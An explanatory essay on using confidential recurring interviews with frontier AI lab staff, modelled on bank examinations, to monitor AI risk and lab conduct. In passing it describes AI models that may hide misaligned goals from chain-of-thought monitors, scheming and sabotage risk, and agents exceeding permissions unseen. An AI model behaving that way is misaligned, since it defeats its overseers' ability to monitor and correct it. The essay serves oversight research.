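# Confidential recurring interviews with frontier AI lab staff as a monitoring tool

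## What an interview programme is and why it is proposed

An interview programme is a standing arrangement in which outsiders interview staff at a frontier AI lab in repeated rounds and promise not to reveal who said what. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable AI models. Since 2024, policy researchers have proposed such interviews as a way for governments, auditors or treaty inspectors to learn about risks, capabilities and safety practices that a lab's published documents leave out. Interviewing staff is an older practice in other fields, where nuclear inspectors, aviation inspectors and bank examiners use it.

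The case for an interview programme starts from a point made by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, that private companies hold critical information about frontier capabilities and governments need it to respond as those capabilities advance. GovAI's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* compares AI with aviation, nuclear power and drug safety, where companies also know more than the state and governments supervise them. Supervisors have broad powers to demand information and broad discretion over how to use it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on how this could work for AI, lists questioning staff among those powers, along with access to documents and a seat in internal meetings. The essay counts only three to six American companies at the frontier, few enough for supervisors to watch each one closely.

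### What outsiders can learn now

Outsiders have six main channels of information about a lab.

| Channel | What it holds | Who writes it | Who selects what outsiders see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | Test results and known risks of a model, published at its release | The lab | The lab |
| Risk report | An argument about how dangerous the lab's models are and why | The lab | The lab |
| Model evaluation | Tests of what a model can do and how it behaves | The lab or an outside evaluator | Largely the lab, through the access it grants |
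| Legally required disclosure | Safety policies, incident reports and other items on a statute's list | The lab | The legislature sets the headings and the lab fills them |
| Tip | A report that a person makes unprompted to a regulator, hotline or journalist | Usually a current or former employee | That person |
| Press report | Whatever a journalist can establish | The journalist | The journalist and the sources |

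The lab writes or filters most of this material, including much of the outside testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products. When a lab gives assessors access to non-public material, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. For example, the lab may have a redaction right, which lets it remove information from an outside report before publication.

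A separate problem is that a system card comes out with a model, but labs use their newest systems internally before then. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) recommends that labs extend their safety policies to internal use and test for scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend) before that use begins. Until a lab writes something down about this period, outsiders could learn about it only from staff.

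Disclosure laws help, but they can leave gaps. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) names three state laws on frontier AI: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. A 2023 federal executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to tell the government about planned models, security measures and the results of safety tests. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) points out that the order did not require a company to tell anyone if its staff came across a worrying capability during development, outside a formal safety test. Any law that ties reporting to formal tests has the same gap.

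Labs do not edit tips and press reports, but these appear only when somebody decides to speak. In March 2024, Perrigo reported in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* that, according to a government-commissioned study, workers at leading labs had significant concerns about the safety of their work. This is useful, but a single report of that kind cannot show whether the concern grew or faded over the following year. Staff also sometimes correct the official account. Leicht complains in *Send Them In* that companies answer lawmakers' letters with replies that their own employees soon disavow. If so, lawmakers get the correction only when an employee volunteers it.

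### The parts of a programme

Anyone setting up an interview programme has to decide who conducts the interviews, whom they interview, what they ask, how often, what they promise the interviewees, and what happens to the answers. The interviewer could be an official, a private auditor or an embedded evaluator, which is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with almost the same access as its staff. The evaluation organisation METR has already interviewed staff at Anthropic. The interviewees could be a handful of safety leads or a broad sample of the workforce. After each round of interviews, the interviewers compare what they heard with earlier rounds. Their findings might go to a regulator, to the lab's board or, in summary, to the public.

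The academic study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has several of these parts, but its interviews were not recurring. Interviewers spoke with 25 researchers, some of them current or former staff of frontier labs, for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They asked whether and on what trajectory AI systems would come to automate AI research, how companies would decide about deployment, and which mitigations and regulatory red lines could be put in place. The study therefore records opinion about the field at one time. An interview programme would return to the same labs some months later with many of the same questions, and would ask about conduct at the particular company as well as about expectations.

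The study also shows a confusion between anonymity and confidentiality that matters here. Its interviewers told participants how they would ensure anonymity, but they actually offered confidentiality, since they knew who each person was and promised not to tell. An answer is anonymous only if nobody, not even the interviewer, can link it to a person, and a live conversation can hardly meet that standard. The interviewers recorded the calls on Google Meet and transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper or with Otter.AI. This is probably harmless for forecasts about the field, but Google Meet would be a strange choice for recording complaints about a named employer, because Google owns a frontier lab.

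Even a well-kept promise of confidentiality protects only the respondent's name. If three people worked on a test and the published finding repeats a detail of it, colleagues may work out who talked. Identifying a source from the content of an answer is called deductive disclosure. Some survey methods offer a different protection, deniability, by designing the question so that a recorded "yes" does not prove that the respondent meant yes.

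The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) surveys people inside AI companies about their awareness of concerns, the barriers to speaking up and the channels for disclosure. Every question is optional, including the name of the employer, and the organisers check the data for contradictions that suggest bad faith. Because a survey like this puts the same questions to everybody, its answers can be counted and compared between years, but only an interviewer can ask what a puzzling answer meant. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* gives the example of bank supervisors asking "How did you get comfortable with that decision?", which would be of little use as a tick-box question. Most of the AI proposals choose semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works through a prepared list of topics but is free to follow up. The list keeps rounds roughly comparable, though less so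 than a questionnaire would.

### Where the proposal comes from

The proposal took shape in 2024 in the work of Akash Wasil, a researcher at Georgetown University, and several co-authors. Wasil, Berglund, Reed, Plueckebaum and Smith gave the method a paper of its own, *Understanding frontier AI capabilities and risks through semi-structured interviews*. *AI Emergency Preparedness*, which builds on it, makes regular interviews the first of ten recommendations to the US government. In that paper Wasil and colleagues want a federal agency to question employees of frontier labs, and they suggest the AI Safety Institute (now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation) or CISA, the cybersecurity agency. The officials would ask about:

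- the most impressive capabilities of the lab's AI;
- how far AI is speeding up research and development;
- the capabilities that cause most concern for national security;
- the company's safety plans and safety culture.

The interviews are meant to give early warning. In one of the paper's scenarios, a new model is accelerating a lab's research tenfold, and some employees worry about what this means for national security. They do not know whom in government to contact, or whether anybody would take them seriously. The scenario is invented, so it is not evidence of how common such employees are, but it shows one cause of silence that interviews remove, because the official comes to the employee. The paper also proposes a hotline staffed by people who understand AI threats, and auditors inside the labs who would hold their own interviews. Its recommendation on interviews does not specify how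 often they would be held or what, if anything, staff would be promised, and both will affect what staff are willing to tell an official.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a second paper from the same summer, considers a country determined to break a treaty on AI development in secret. Rewards and legal protection for whistleblowers may achieve nothing, because the country can physically or digitally stop employees from contacting the verifying authority. Regular in-person conversations would keep employees in contact with it. The paper also includes interviews with key personnel in inspections of AI developers, alongside code review. It notes that a country could evade inspection by doing the forbidden work in an organisation that has not registered as an AI developer. Interviewers could not question that organisation's staff, because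 they have access only to registered developers.

Later work on treaties specifies some of the conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors interview staff in neutral settings, with guarantees for their safety, and rates the method as highly feasible within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) is more cautious. It distinguishes interviews from whistleblowing because a whistleblower intends to reveal a violation, whereas an interviewee may reveal one by accident. An interviewee who has prepared to lie will reveal less, and the paper suggests that interviews would be relatively robust if lie detection were more reliable. Because staff might also let slip sensitive information, it proposes limiting questions to a narrow scope agreed in advance.

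That last safeguard works against the original idea. Wasil's questions are open because nobody knows beforehand which capability will matter, and a narrow agreed scope excludes answers that nobody expected. In a treaty between rival states, the narrow version may be the only one either side accepts. A domestic agency with a legal duty of secrecy could probably ask broader questions.

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposed that independent private auditors verify labs' safety and security claims, and evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep and secure access to non-public information. Staff interviews are one form of access, alongside model internals, training processes, records of computing use and governance records. The paper defines four levels of assurance, which determine how much of each the auditors get. It recommends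 the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced labs, because auditors would have more access than at the first and rely less on the company's own statements. At the fourth, they could rule out any materially significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible, according to the paper. Interviews need no new technology, so they are one of the few checks on a company's statements that auditors could use more heavily now.

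Recurring interviews could also fit into the auditing scheme. Brundage and colleagues propose combining automated monitoring of things that change daily, reviews after major events, and periodic deep assessments of things that change more slowly, such as governance and safety culture. Interviews fit best in the periodic assessments. However, an auditor checks whether the lab meets claims and standards, whereas Wasil's official starts from what the employee finds alarming. A lab could satisfy every claim it has published while its engineers worry about something those claims don't cover. An audit interview would reveal this worry only if the auditor left time for open questions, and Brundage and colleagues do want auditors to be free to adjust their scope as issues emerge.

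An older proposal, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), would keep the questioning inside the company. Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works, and they normally report to the board of directors rather than to the managers whose work they examine. Because they are employees, they can speak to anyone in the company without putting trade secrets at risk. But this also means that outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them, and a worried engineer has to confide in a colleague. Internal audit can make a board better informed, and its records would be useful to an outside interviewer, but it cannot replace one.

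### Silence, retaliation and capture

None of these proposals works if staff say nothing, so they all depend on the candour rate, the probability that a person who knows of a problem reports it when asked. If ten people know and the rate is 0.2, an interviewer who reaches all ten can expect two to mention it, but one who reaches only three will quite often hear nothing. How much lab employees say in public is not a reliable guide to this rate. According to a copy of the signature list captured on July 28 (akrolsmir 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed the public statement of that name, and 267 of them, almost a quarter, had withheld their names even though they had chosen to take part. The list cannot show how many others agreed but did not sign. Some staff also coordinate their silence. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes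 that finance firms must keep business conversations on channels that supervisors can read, but that people can still talk privately in person.

Retaliation is harm that an employer does to an employee because of what the employee reported. It includes dismissal, but much of a lab employee's wealth may be in company shares, so the threat can also be financial and can outlast the job. In 2024 OpenAI assured current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, the shares they had already earned, regardless of any non-disparagement agreements they had signed. An interviewer's promise of confidentiality has to be credible to someone with that much at stake, and it has to hold after the findings are published. Removing detail from the findings protects the source but leaves the regulator with less to act on.

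Capture is the drift of an overseer towards the interests or outlook of the company it oversees. The essay on continuous supervision distinguishes material capture, where officials go easy on a firm that may later hire them, from cultural capture, where constant contact with well-regarded people leads officials to adopt their views. It concedes that supervision tends to make capture worse. An interview programme carries the same risk, because the interviewer needs the lab's permission to enter the building and the staff's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, bar companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and impose cooling-off periods on people who move between labs and audit firms. These rules mainly address material capture. Rotating interviewers would do more to prevent cultural capture, but staff are likely to say more to someone who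 kept their confidence last time, and a new interviewer has to learn from scratch how the company works.

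## What staff can reveal that documents cannot

A lab's files contain only what somebody had a reason to write down. Staff can add six kinds of knowledge: the reasons behind decisions, the rules that people bypass, pressure to ship, dissent that had no effect, expectations about unreleased models, and where in the records to find what matters. These vary widely in how easy they are to talk about and to check.

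### Six kinds of knowledge

Documents probably most often leave out the reasons for a decision. Suppose a team lead decides on a call to test a model for help with biological weapons using last year's questions, because writing harder ones would take three weeks. The system card then reports an accurate score, and only the people on the call know that the team considered a harder test. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a related real case. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares its public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, the company gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts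 that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two versions show that the public wording was firmer, and an interviewer would have to ask the people who drafted it to learn why.

Staff also know which rules people work around. Suppose a lab requires a second engineer to approve every new permission for an AI agent, but on night shifts one engineer uses a colleague's unlocked laptop to approve their own requests. An auditor who reads the log will see two names every time and conclude that the control works. But most of the people who know about the laptop also use it, so an honest answer in an interview would incriminate them or a friend.

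Pressure to ship leaves little on paper, because a manager rarely needs to put it in an order. A manager might mention three times in a week that the launch is on Thursday, and a tester might then decide not to repeat a borderline test. Dissent can also disappear from the record. A researcher might comment on a draft risk report that a threshold looks crossed, a colleague might mark the comment as resolved, and the final file would show no sign of it. These examples are hypothetical, but they show what a formal complaints channel would miss. During its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked whether any whistleblowing had occurred over the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its safety policy in connection with sabotage. That reply covers complaints that somebody filed, but not an objection that somebody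 raised in a meeting and then dropped.

Staff can discuss their expectations about unreleased models more easily, since nobody has done anything wrong, and these expectations can give the earliest warning. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic has shared written forecasts of a future model's metrics with METR. A researcher can add whether the team still believes the forecast and what result would surprise them. The one-off interviews with 25 AI researchers in 2025 mostly collected this kind of knowledge. A programme that interviews the same people repeatedly can also compare their forecasts with what happened and learn whose forecasts deserve more weight.

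Finally, staff can tell an outsider where to look. The records are becoming too large for anybody to read through. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. To take a hypothetical example, an engineer who remembers that one team's monitoring was down for a week in June could save an auditor months. Sometimes the useful information is just a date. Brinsa explains that METR used the day most employees got access to each model to place Anthropic's unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. An outsider who counted from public launches would have missed the unreleased models.

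### What follow-up questions changed in 2025

In a pilot sabotage report that METR reviewed in 2025, Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR began its official review on August 20 with the unredacted report and an internal critique by another Anthropic team. It then sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR's judgement would depend on. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain its answer.

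Several items concerned the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions, but a model penalised in training for writing such intentions down may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic at first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. It later published information on the subject in the system card of a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The first answer seems to have come from miscommunication inside the company.

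The correction was relevant to one of METR's main objections, which was that Opus 4 could hold misaligned goals without writing about them, especially if training had discouraged it from doing so. This possibility slightly reduced METR's confidence in the report, but METR still agreed that the risk was low because the model's capabilities were limited and experience with earlier models was reassuring. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version lists 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of the earlier issues.

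METR received some of its follow-up answers in writing and others in calls with key employees, so the episode is better evidence for asking follow-up questions than for conducting interviews. It also shows that a lab can give a wrong answer in good faith, which is a risk for anyone relying on questionnaires.

METR also asked Anthropic for structured interviews with employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, so that it could catch misrepresentations in them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact volunteers and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the checklist answers.

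One interview is very weak evidence. If one in five eligible employees knows about an error, a randomly chosen interviewee will miss it four times out of five, even if everyone is candid. An interviewee who shares the company's mistake will confirm it, and the chain-of-thought answer was apparently a mistake of this kind. METR had asked Anthropic to make the checklist available internally so that employees could read their employer's answers. This is an easy way to find errors, but employees who have read the answers can no longer be interviewed blind, so the interviews should come first.

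### What interviews added to the estimate of doubled progress

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader exercise, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, independently of any model release, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. An interview programme would also need to recur in this way. But METR relied mainly on tests and on what the companies supplied, and a company's answers have the weakness that the checklist exposed.

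Interviews had a more visible role in METR's next large engagement at Anthropic, which asked how much AI was accelerating the company's own research and development. This is hard to study from outside. Anthropic concedes in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and CSET finds in *When AI Builds AI* that the evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. CSET also says that recent disclosure laws do not focus on this acceleration.

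METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people had worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also lists employee surveys among the evidence. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

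Anthropic tracks its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that these scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. More benchmark data may not settle which explanation is right, but someone who ran the earlier tests might know.

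The interviews mainly helped interpret the evidence. Brinsa describes them as time with researchers who could explain what the numbers meant. Interpretation was needed because much of the evidence that Anthropic later redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and METR reports that Anthropic's own researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. An outsider with only the data might have picked one reading and never learned that the people who produced the data were unsure about it.

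One published statement plainly rests on what staff said. METR judged that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, but researchers told it they saw "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions could come soon. Wasil and colleagues hoped to get this kind of early warning from interviews, and a benchmark score would not have provided it.

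The interviews probably also influenced METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. METR used data on computing power to reject with confidence one rival explanation, that Anthropic had simply increased its training compute faster. But estimating AI's share of the acceleration takes judgement about how the work gets done. Readers cannot tell how much the interviews affected the guess, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

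Neither engagement shows what staff would say about misconduct. In 2025 METR asked about the technical basis of a risk report, and in 2026, at the company's invitation, it asked about speed (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). An employee can discuss either subject without accusing anybody. So the claim that interviews would uncover bypassed rules, pressure to ship or abandoned objections at an AI lab still rests on argument and the experience of other industries.

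### Where staff are poor witnesses

People judge badly how much AI speeds up their own work. The best-known evidence is a randomised trial that METR published in July 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Even after finishing the work, they believed it had cut their time by 20%, but the tasks had taken them 19% longer when they could use AI.

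The slowdown finding is now out of date, because those developers were using tools from early 2025. The forecasting group AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times. METR thought even these figures were too low, because people who expected AI to be useful to them were less likely to take part. But there is no obvious reason why better tools would have made people better at judging their own speed.

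METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. The median estimates were 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the measure, and 3 times for speed. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, since people can finish tasks faster without the tasks being worth more. If an interviewer asks "how much does AI help you?" without specifying speed or value, engineers with identical experience could therefore give answers that differ by a factor of two.

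The survey also asked about other years. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. The 2025 figure fits poorly with the trial, whose developers were losing time with AI at around that date. The two groups were different people doing different work, so both results can be true, but the survey figure is a recollection rather than a measurement. Respondents were consistent, and METR removed only 3% of them for anomalous answers, but they may all share the same bias. METR doubts the size of the answers partly because its own staff gave low ones.

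Lab employees give even larger numbers. In March 2026 the median respondent in a poll of 130 Anthropic research staff estimated that output was about four times as high with the model Mythos Preview, according to gentic.news. This does not directly contradict METR's later estimate of twofold progress, because researchers' output is only one of the things that determine how fast models improve. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks Anthropic to define the speed-up more precisely, and suggests that ideally a third party, rather than Anthropic, should survey or interview employees, managers and leaders. That would help if staff were telling their employer what it wanted to hear, but not if they were honestly mistaken, as the developers in the 2025 trial were even when answering to an outside organisation. METR (2026) cited its earlier research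 on such surveys when it discounted a small staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

Counting output instead of asking people still requires judgement. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was as good and as concise as before, applied standard economic models, and inferred that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Others at METR disagree. The estimate depends largely on whether the new lines are worth as much as the old ones, which the engineers who review them are well placed to judge.

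Forecasts from people outside the lab have been no more accurate. Mowshowitz recalls that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. So staff expectations are worth collecting despite being unreliable, as long as somebody checks them later.

Staff no longer see much of the work AI agents do for them. Wilmers and colleagues calculate that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If an interviewer asks whether an agent ever exceeded its permissions, an employee may sincerely say no even though no human has read the agent's work. Agent logs, if the lab keeps them, are better evidence on that question.

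### What to ask and what to measure

Interviews are well suited to questions about things a person saw, took part in or heard the reasons for. Measurement is better for establishing sizes and rates, and especially for comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, which nobody has experienced.

| Question | Where to get the answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the lab shorten a test or change a report's wording? | Interviews | Often only the people involved know |
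| Did anyone feel unable to delay a launch? | Interviews with several people | It is an experience, and one person's view may be unusual |
| Do people work around a safety rule? | Interviews, then logs | Staff know the method, and logs may show how often people use it |
| Did training put pressure on the chain of thought? | Training records, after interviews | Staff may sincerely believe the wrong answer |
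| What will the next model be able to do? | Interviews, checked in a later round | Staff see early signs, but their forecasts need scoring |
| How much faster is research because of AI? | Benchmarks and controlled trials | People misjudge even their own speed |
| What did AI agents do unsupervised? | Logs | Perhaps nobody watched |

Where the table names two sources, the auditor mainly uses the interview to decide which records to request. For example, METR planned to check the division of computing power between safety research and capabilities research at Anthropic in 2026, but the company dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, as Bot Mutiny notes. Interviews could not have replaced the check, because a safety researcher knows how long the team waits for computing time but probably not what share of the company's total it receives. Still, if several researchers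 independently say that the waits became much longer in May, an auditor knows which months of allocation records to ask for, and the lab can withhold them only by refusing a specific request.

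## How bank examiners question staff

Bank examiners routinely ask staff how something works and then check the answer against the records. Three federal agencies examine banks in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They publish the manuals their examiners follow. The OCC's *Bank Supervision Process* (2018) covers an examination from planning through follow-up.

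### An examination, step by step

The examiner in charge begins with a strategy for the particular bank, with objectives, at least one of which every planned activity must serve. Before the team arrives, the examiner reviews the agency's records on the bank and data on customer complaints, discusses the scope with the bank's managers, and sends a letter requesting documents. The team studies whatever the bank supplies in advance, so by the first interview the examiners should already know the bank's official account and can use the time to ask about gaps and oddities.

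The visit opens with an entrance meeting, where the examiner in charge explains the scope of the examination to management and confirms which staff will be available. The team talks to managers throughout the examination, and meets internal auditors, external auditors and the board's audit committee as often as the bank's size and risks require. The OCC tells examiners to let bankers explain the reasons for their actions, which are often missing from the files.

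Examiners then check what staff have told them. They have to test samples of transactions periodically, even in areas that look low-risk, to confirm that the bank's controls work. Suppose the head of lending says that a committee approves every large loan. The examiner can pull twenty large loans and look for the committee's approval. If two lack it, the examiner can ask the loan officers what happened. A bad interview can also lead to more intensive checks, which examiners make when managers restrict access to records, when the bank's auditors cannot explain a significant deficiency, or when managers' conduct raises doubts about their integrity.

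Examiners discuss preliminary findings with management as they go, so the bank can correct misunderstandings. If a disagreement remains, they must describe management's position accurately to their own superiors. At the exit meeting, the examiner in charge presents the conclusions and asks managers to commit to fixing the deficiencies. Examiners normally raise an issue with management before raising it with the board, but their superiors can decide to approach the board confidentially.

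The agency also rates the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS), and gives it an overall rating. Interviews probably matter most for the management rating, since the other five depend more on figures. Banks care about the ratings because a small bank with good ones can qualify for a full examination every 18 months instead of every 12, and a "well managed" status affects which businesses a bank's parent company may enter.

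The written report goes to the board, and each member normally signs a page confirming that they have read it. The report includes a notice that its information comes partly from statements by directors, officers and employees. Serious deficiencies appear as Matters Requiring Attention (MRAs). For each one, the examiner describes the problem, its cause if known, its likely consequence, the correction required, and the bank's commitment to a plan with dates and responsible staff.

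To follow up, examiners first verify that the bank made the correction, then validate that it works. A problem that comes back within five years of the first warning counts as a repeat, and an uncorrected one can lead to an enforcement order. According to an inspector general, Federal Reserve staff took several months to update banks' marks after the banks had resolved the issues (Campbell 2026, *Fed examiners were 'untimely' in closing supervisory findings*). An interview programme that compares one round with the next would have the same trouble if nobody recorded when a lab fixed something.

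### Resident examiners

How closely examiners stay in contact with a bank depends on its size and complexity. A community bank has a portfolio manager at the OCC who keeps in touch between examinations, and a single examination usually satisfies the legal requirement. A midsize or large bank has a full-time examiner in charge. The largest and most complex banks have full-time teams, with experienced examiners leading the work on particular areas. These teams usually complete the required full examination through narrower ones during the year, each covering one product, function or risk.

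Examiners who visit periodically see a bank that has had time to prepare. Resident examiners can hear about a problem the week it arises, ask the same person the same question two months later, and notice if the explanation has changed. Their presence may also protect sources. If examiners talk to twenty people in an ordinary week, colleagues can infer little from any one conversation, whereas a single meeting during a rare visit attracts attention.

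Resident examiners can grow too familiar with the bank they supervise, which can lead to regulatory capture. The OCC periodically rotates lead examiners at midsize and large banks, partly to keep the examiners objective. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026 resembled a long, narrow examination more than a residency, because the team had one main question and an end date.

### Legal powers and secrecy

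Federal law gives OCC examiners prompt and unrestricted access to a bank's officers, directors and employees, and to all its records. The OCC takes this to mean that examiners must be able to communicate freely with staff. It also objects to messaging tools that permanently delete internal communications, because examiners may need to read them.

A bank risks an enforcement action if it is slow to provide access or if its managers hinder staff from providing it. Individuals who obstruct an examination can face criminal prosecution, and a separate federal law makes it a crime to lie knowingly to a federal official about a material fact. These penalties give an employee a strong reason not to lie but a much weaker reason to volunteer something the examiner has not asked about, so they raise the candour rate less than they may appear to.

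Examination findings are secret and are legally termed confidential supervisory information. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) describes this term as generally covering the examination records and correspondence that the bank examination privilege protects. The report of examination remains the OCC's property. The bank may not publish it, but may show it to its own directors, officers, employees, lawyers and auditors when business requires it. This secrecy protects the bank from its depositors and competitors, but it doesn't protect an employee from the bank, because the employee's managers and directors read the findings.

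A person who brings an examiner allegations of misconduct can ask for confidentiality, but the OCC promises only to try. If possible, the examiner should give several warnings before hearing the information:

- bank staff may work out who the informant is from the inquiry that follows;
- another agency, such as the Justice Department, may ask for the name;
- if a criminal prosecution results, a court may order the government to disclose the name to the defendant.

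Deductive disclosure can happen long before anyone publishes a finding. An examiner who suddenly asks for the access logs for one week in June reveals to the bank that somebody mentioned that week. The same would happen at an AI lab if interviewers used what staff told them to make precise requests for records. Asking for a longer period, or for several kinds of record at once, would hide the source better but take more work.

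In the summer of 2026 the FDIC and the OCC proposed loosening their secrecy rules so that banks could share supervisory information with affiliates, service providers and merger partners, generally without asking permission each time. Under the OCC's proposal, trade associations could also receive anonymised information under a written agreement, according to Sidley's *OCC Proposes Easing Non-Public Information Disclosure Rules and Removing Criminal Penalty References*. The ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the proposal would end heightened confidentiality after 25 years. As more people read a document, it becomes more likely that one of them might recognise a source, even if the document names nobody.

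The agencies have become stricter about the most sensitive data. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* that they will limit what examiners send and store, use on-site review as an alternative, and notify banks of data compromises within 72 hours. On-site review would suit AI labs, whose model weights and training methods are attractive to thieves. It would suit interview notes less well, because the lab could more easily read notes that never leave its premises.

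### The Dutch examinations of behaviour and culture

American examiners need to know a bank's culture as background, while the Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), examines it directly. According to DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture*, the 2008 financial crisis convinced DNB that supervising "figures and facts" was no longer enough. It set up a specialist department in November 2010 and began examinations in 2011. An article on VoxEU describes DNB as the first supervisor in the world to target culture and behaviour as risk factors.

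The examiners combine surveys, interviews and observation of meetings, and can use each method to correct the others. For example, most directors might report in a survey that they feel free to challenge the chief executive, but an observer might then see nobody do so at a board meeting. From the survey alone, examiners would have recorded a healthy board, but the silence at the meeting could reflect either fear or agreement. To find out which, they can interview each director about a particular agenda item, asking whether the director had doubts and, if so, what stopped them from speaking up.

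DNB developed these methods over several years. From May 2011 it carried out roughly 30 surveys among banks, insurers and pension funds of varying sizes, according to its *Methods for supervising behaviour and culture*. In *The next step*, Wijnand Nuijts, the department's head, writes that DNB produced several versions of a later instrument, "Integrity climate", between 2014 and 2017, partly in parallel with two international reports on misconduct. A tested questionnaire for AI labs would probably also take more than one round to get right.

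By 2015 DNB had completed about 50 examinations. After about eight years of the programme, FINSIA, an Australasian professional body for finance, put the total at 100, carried out by a team of 13 experts. Most had uncovered behavioural patterns that might create risks. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection*, which covers examinations at 19 banks since 2015, says that most were triggered by a concern about behaviour or culture. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how common such patterns are at banks in general.

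Thirteen people did a hundred assessments in eight years, or about one per person per year, although the team also spent time educating boards. At that rate, examining each of the three to six American frontier labs once a year might take fewer than ten specialists, even if a lab takes somewhat longer to understand than a bank.

The evidence on how banks responded comes mainly from the supervisor, DNB, which was judging its own programme. DNB (2023) concluded that much had improved at banks over more than a decade, but that executives and supervisory board members should spend more time on reflection. This is encouraging, though Dutch banks had other reasons to change after 2008. The approach relies more on persuasion than on orders, so it depends heavily on a bank's willingness to discuss its behaviour, and a board could feign agreement to end the examination.

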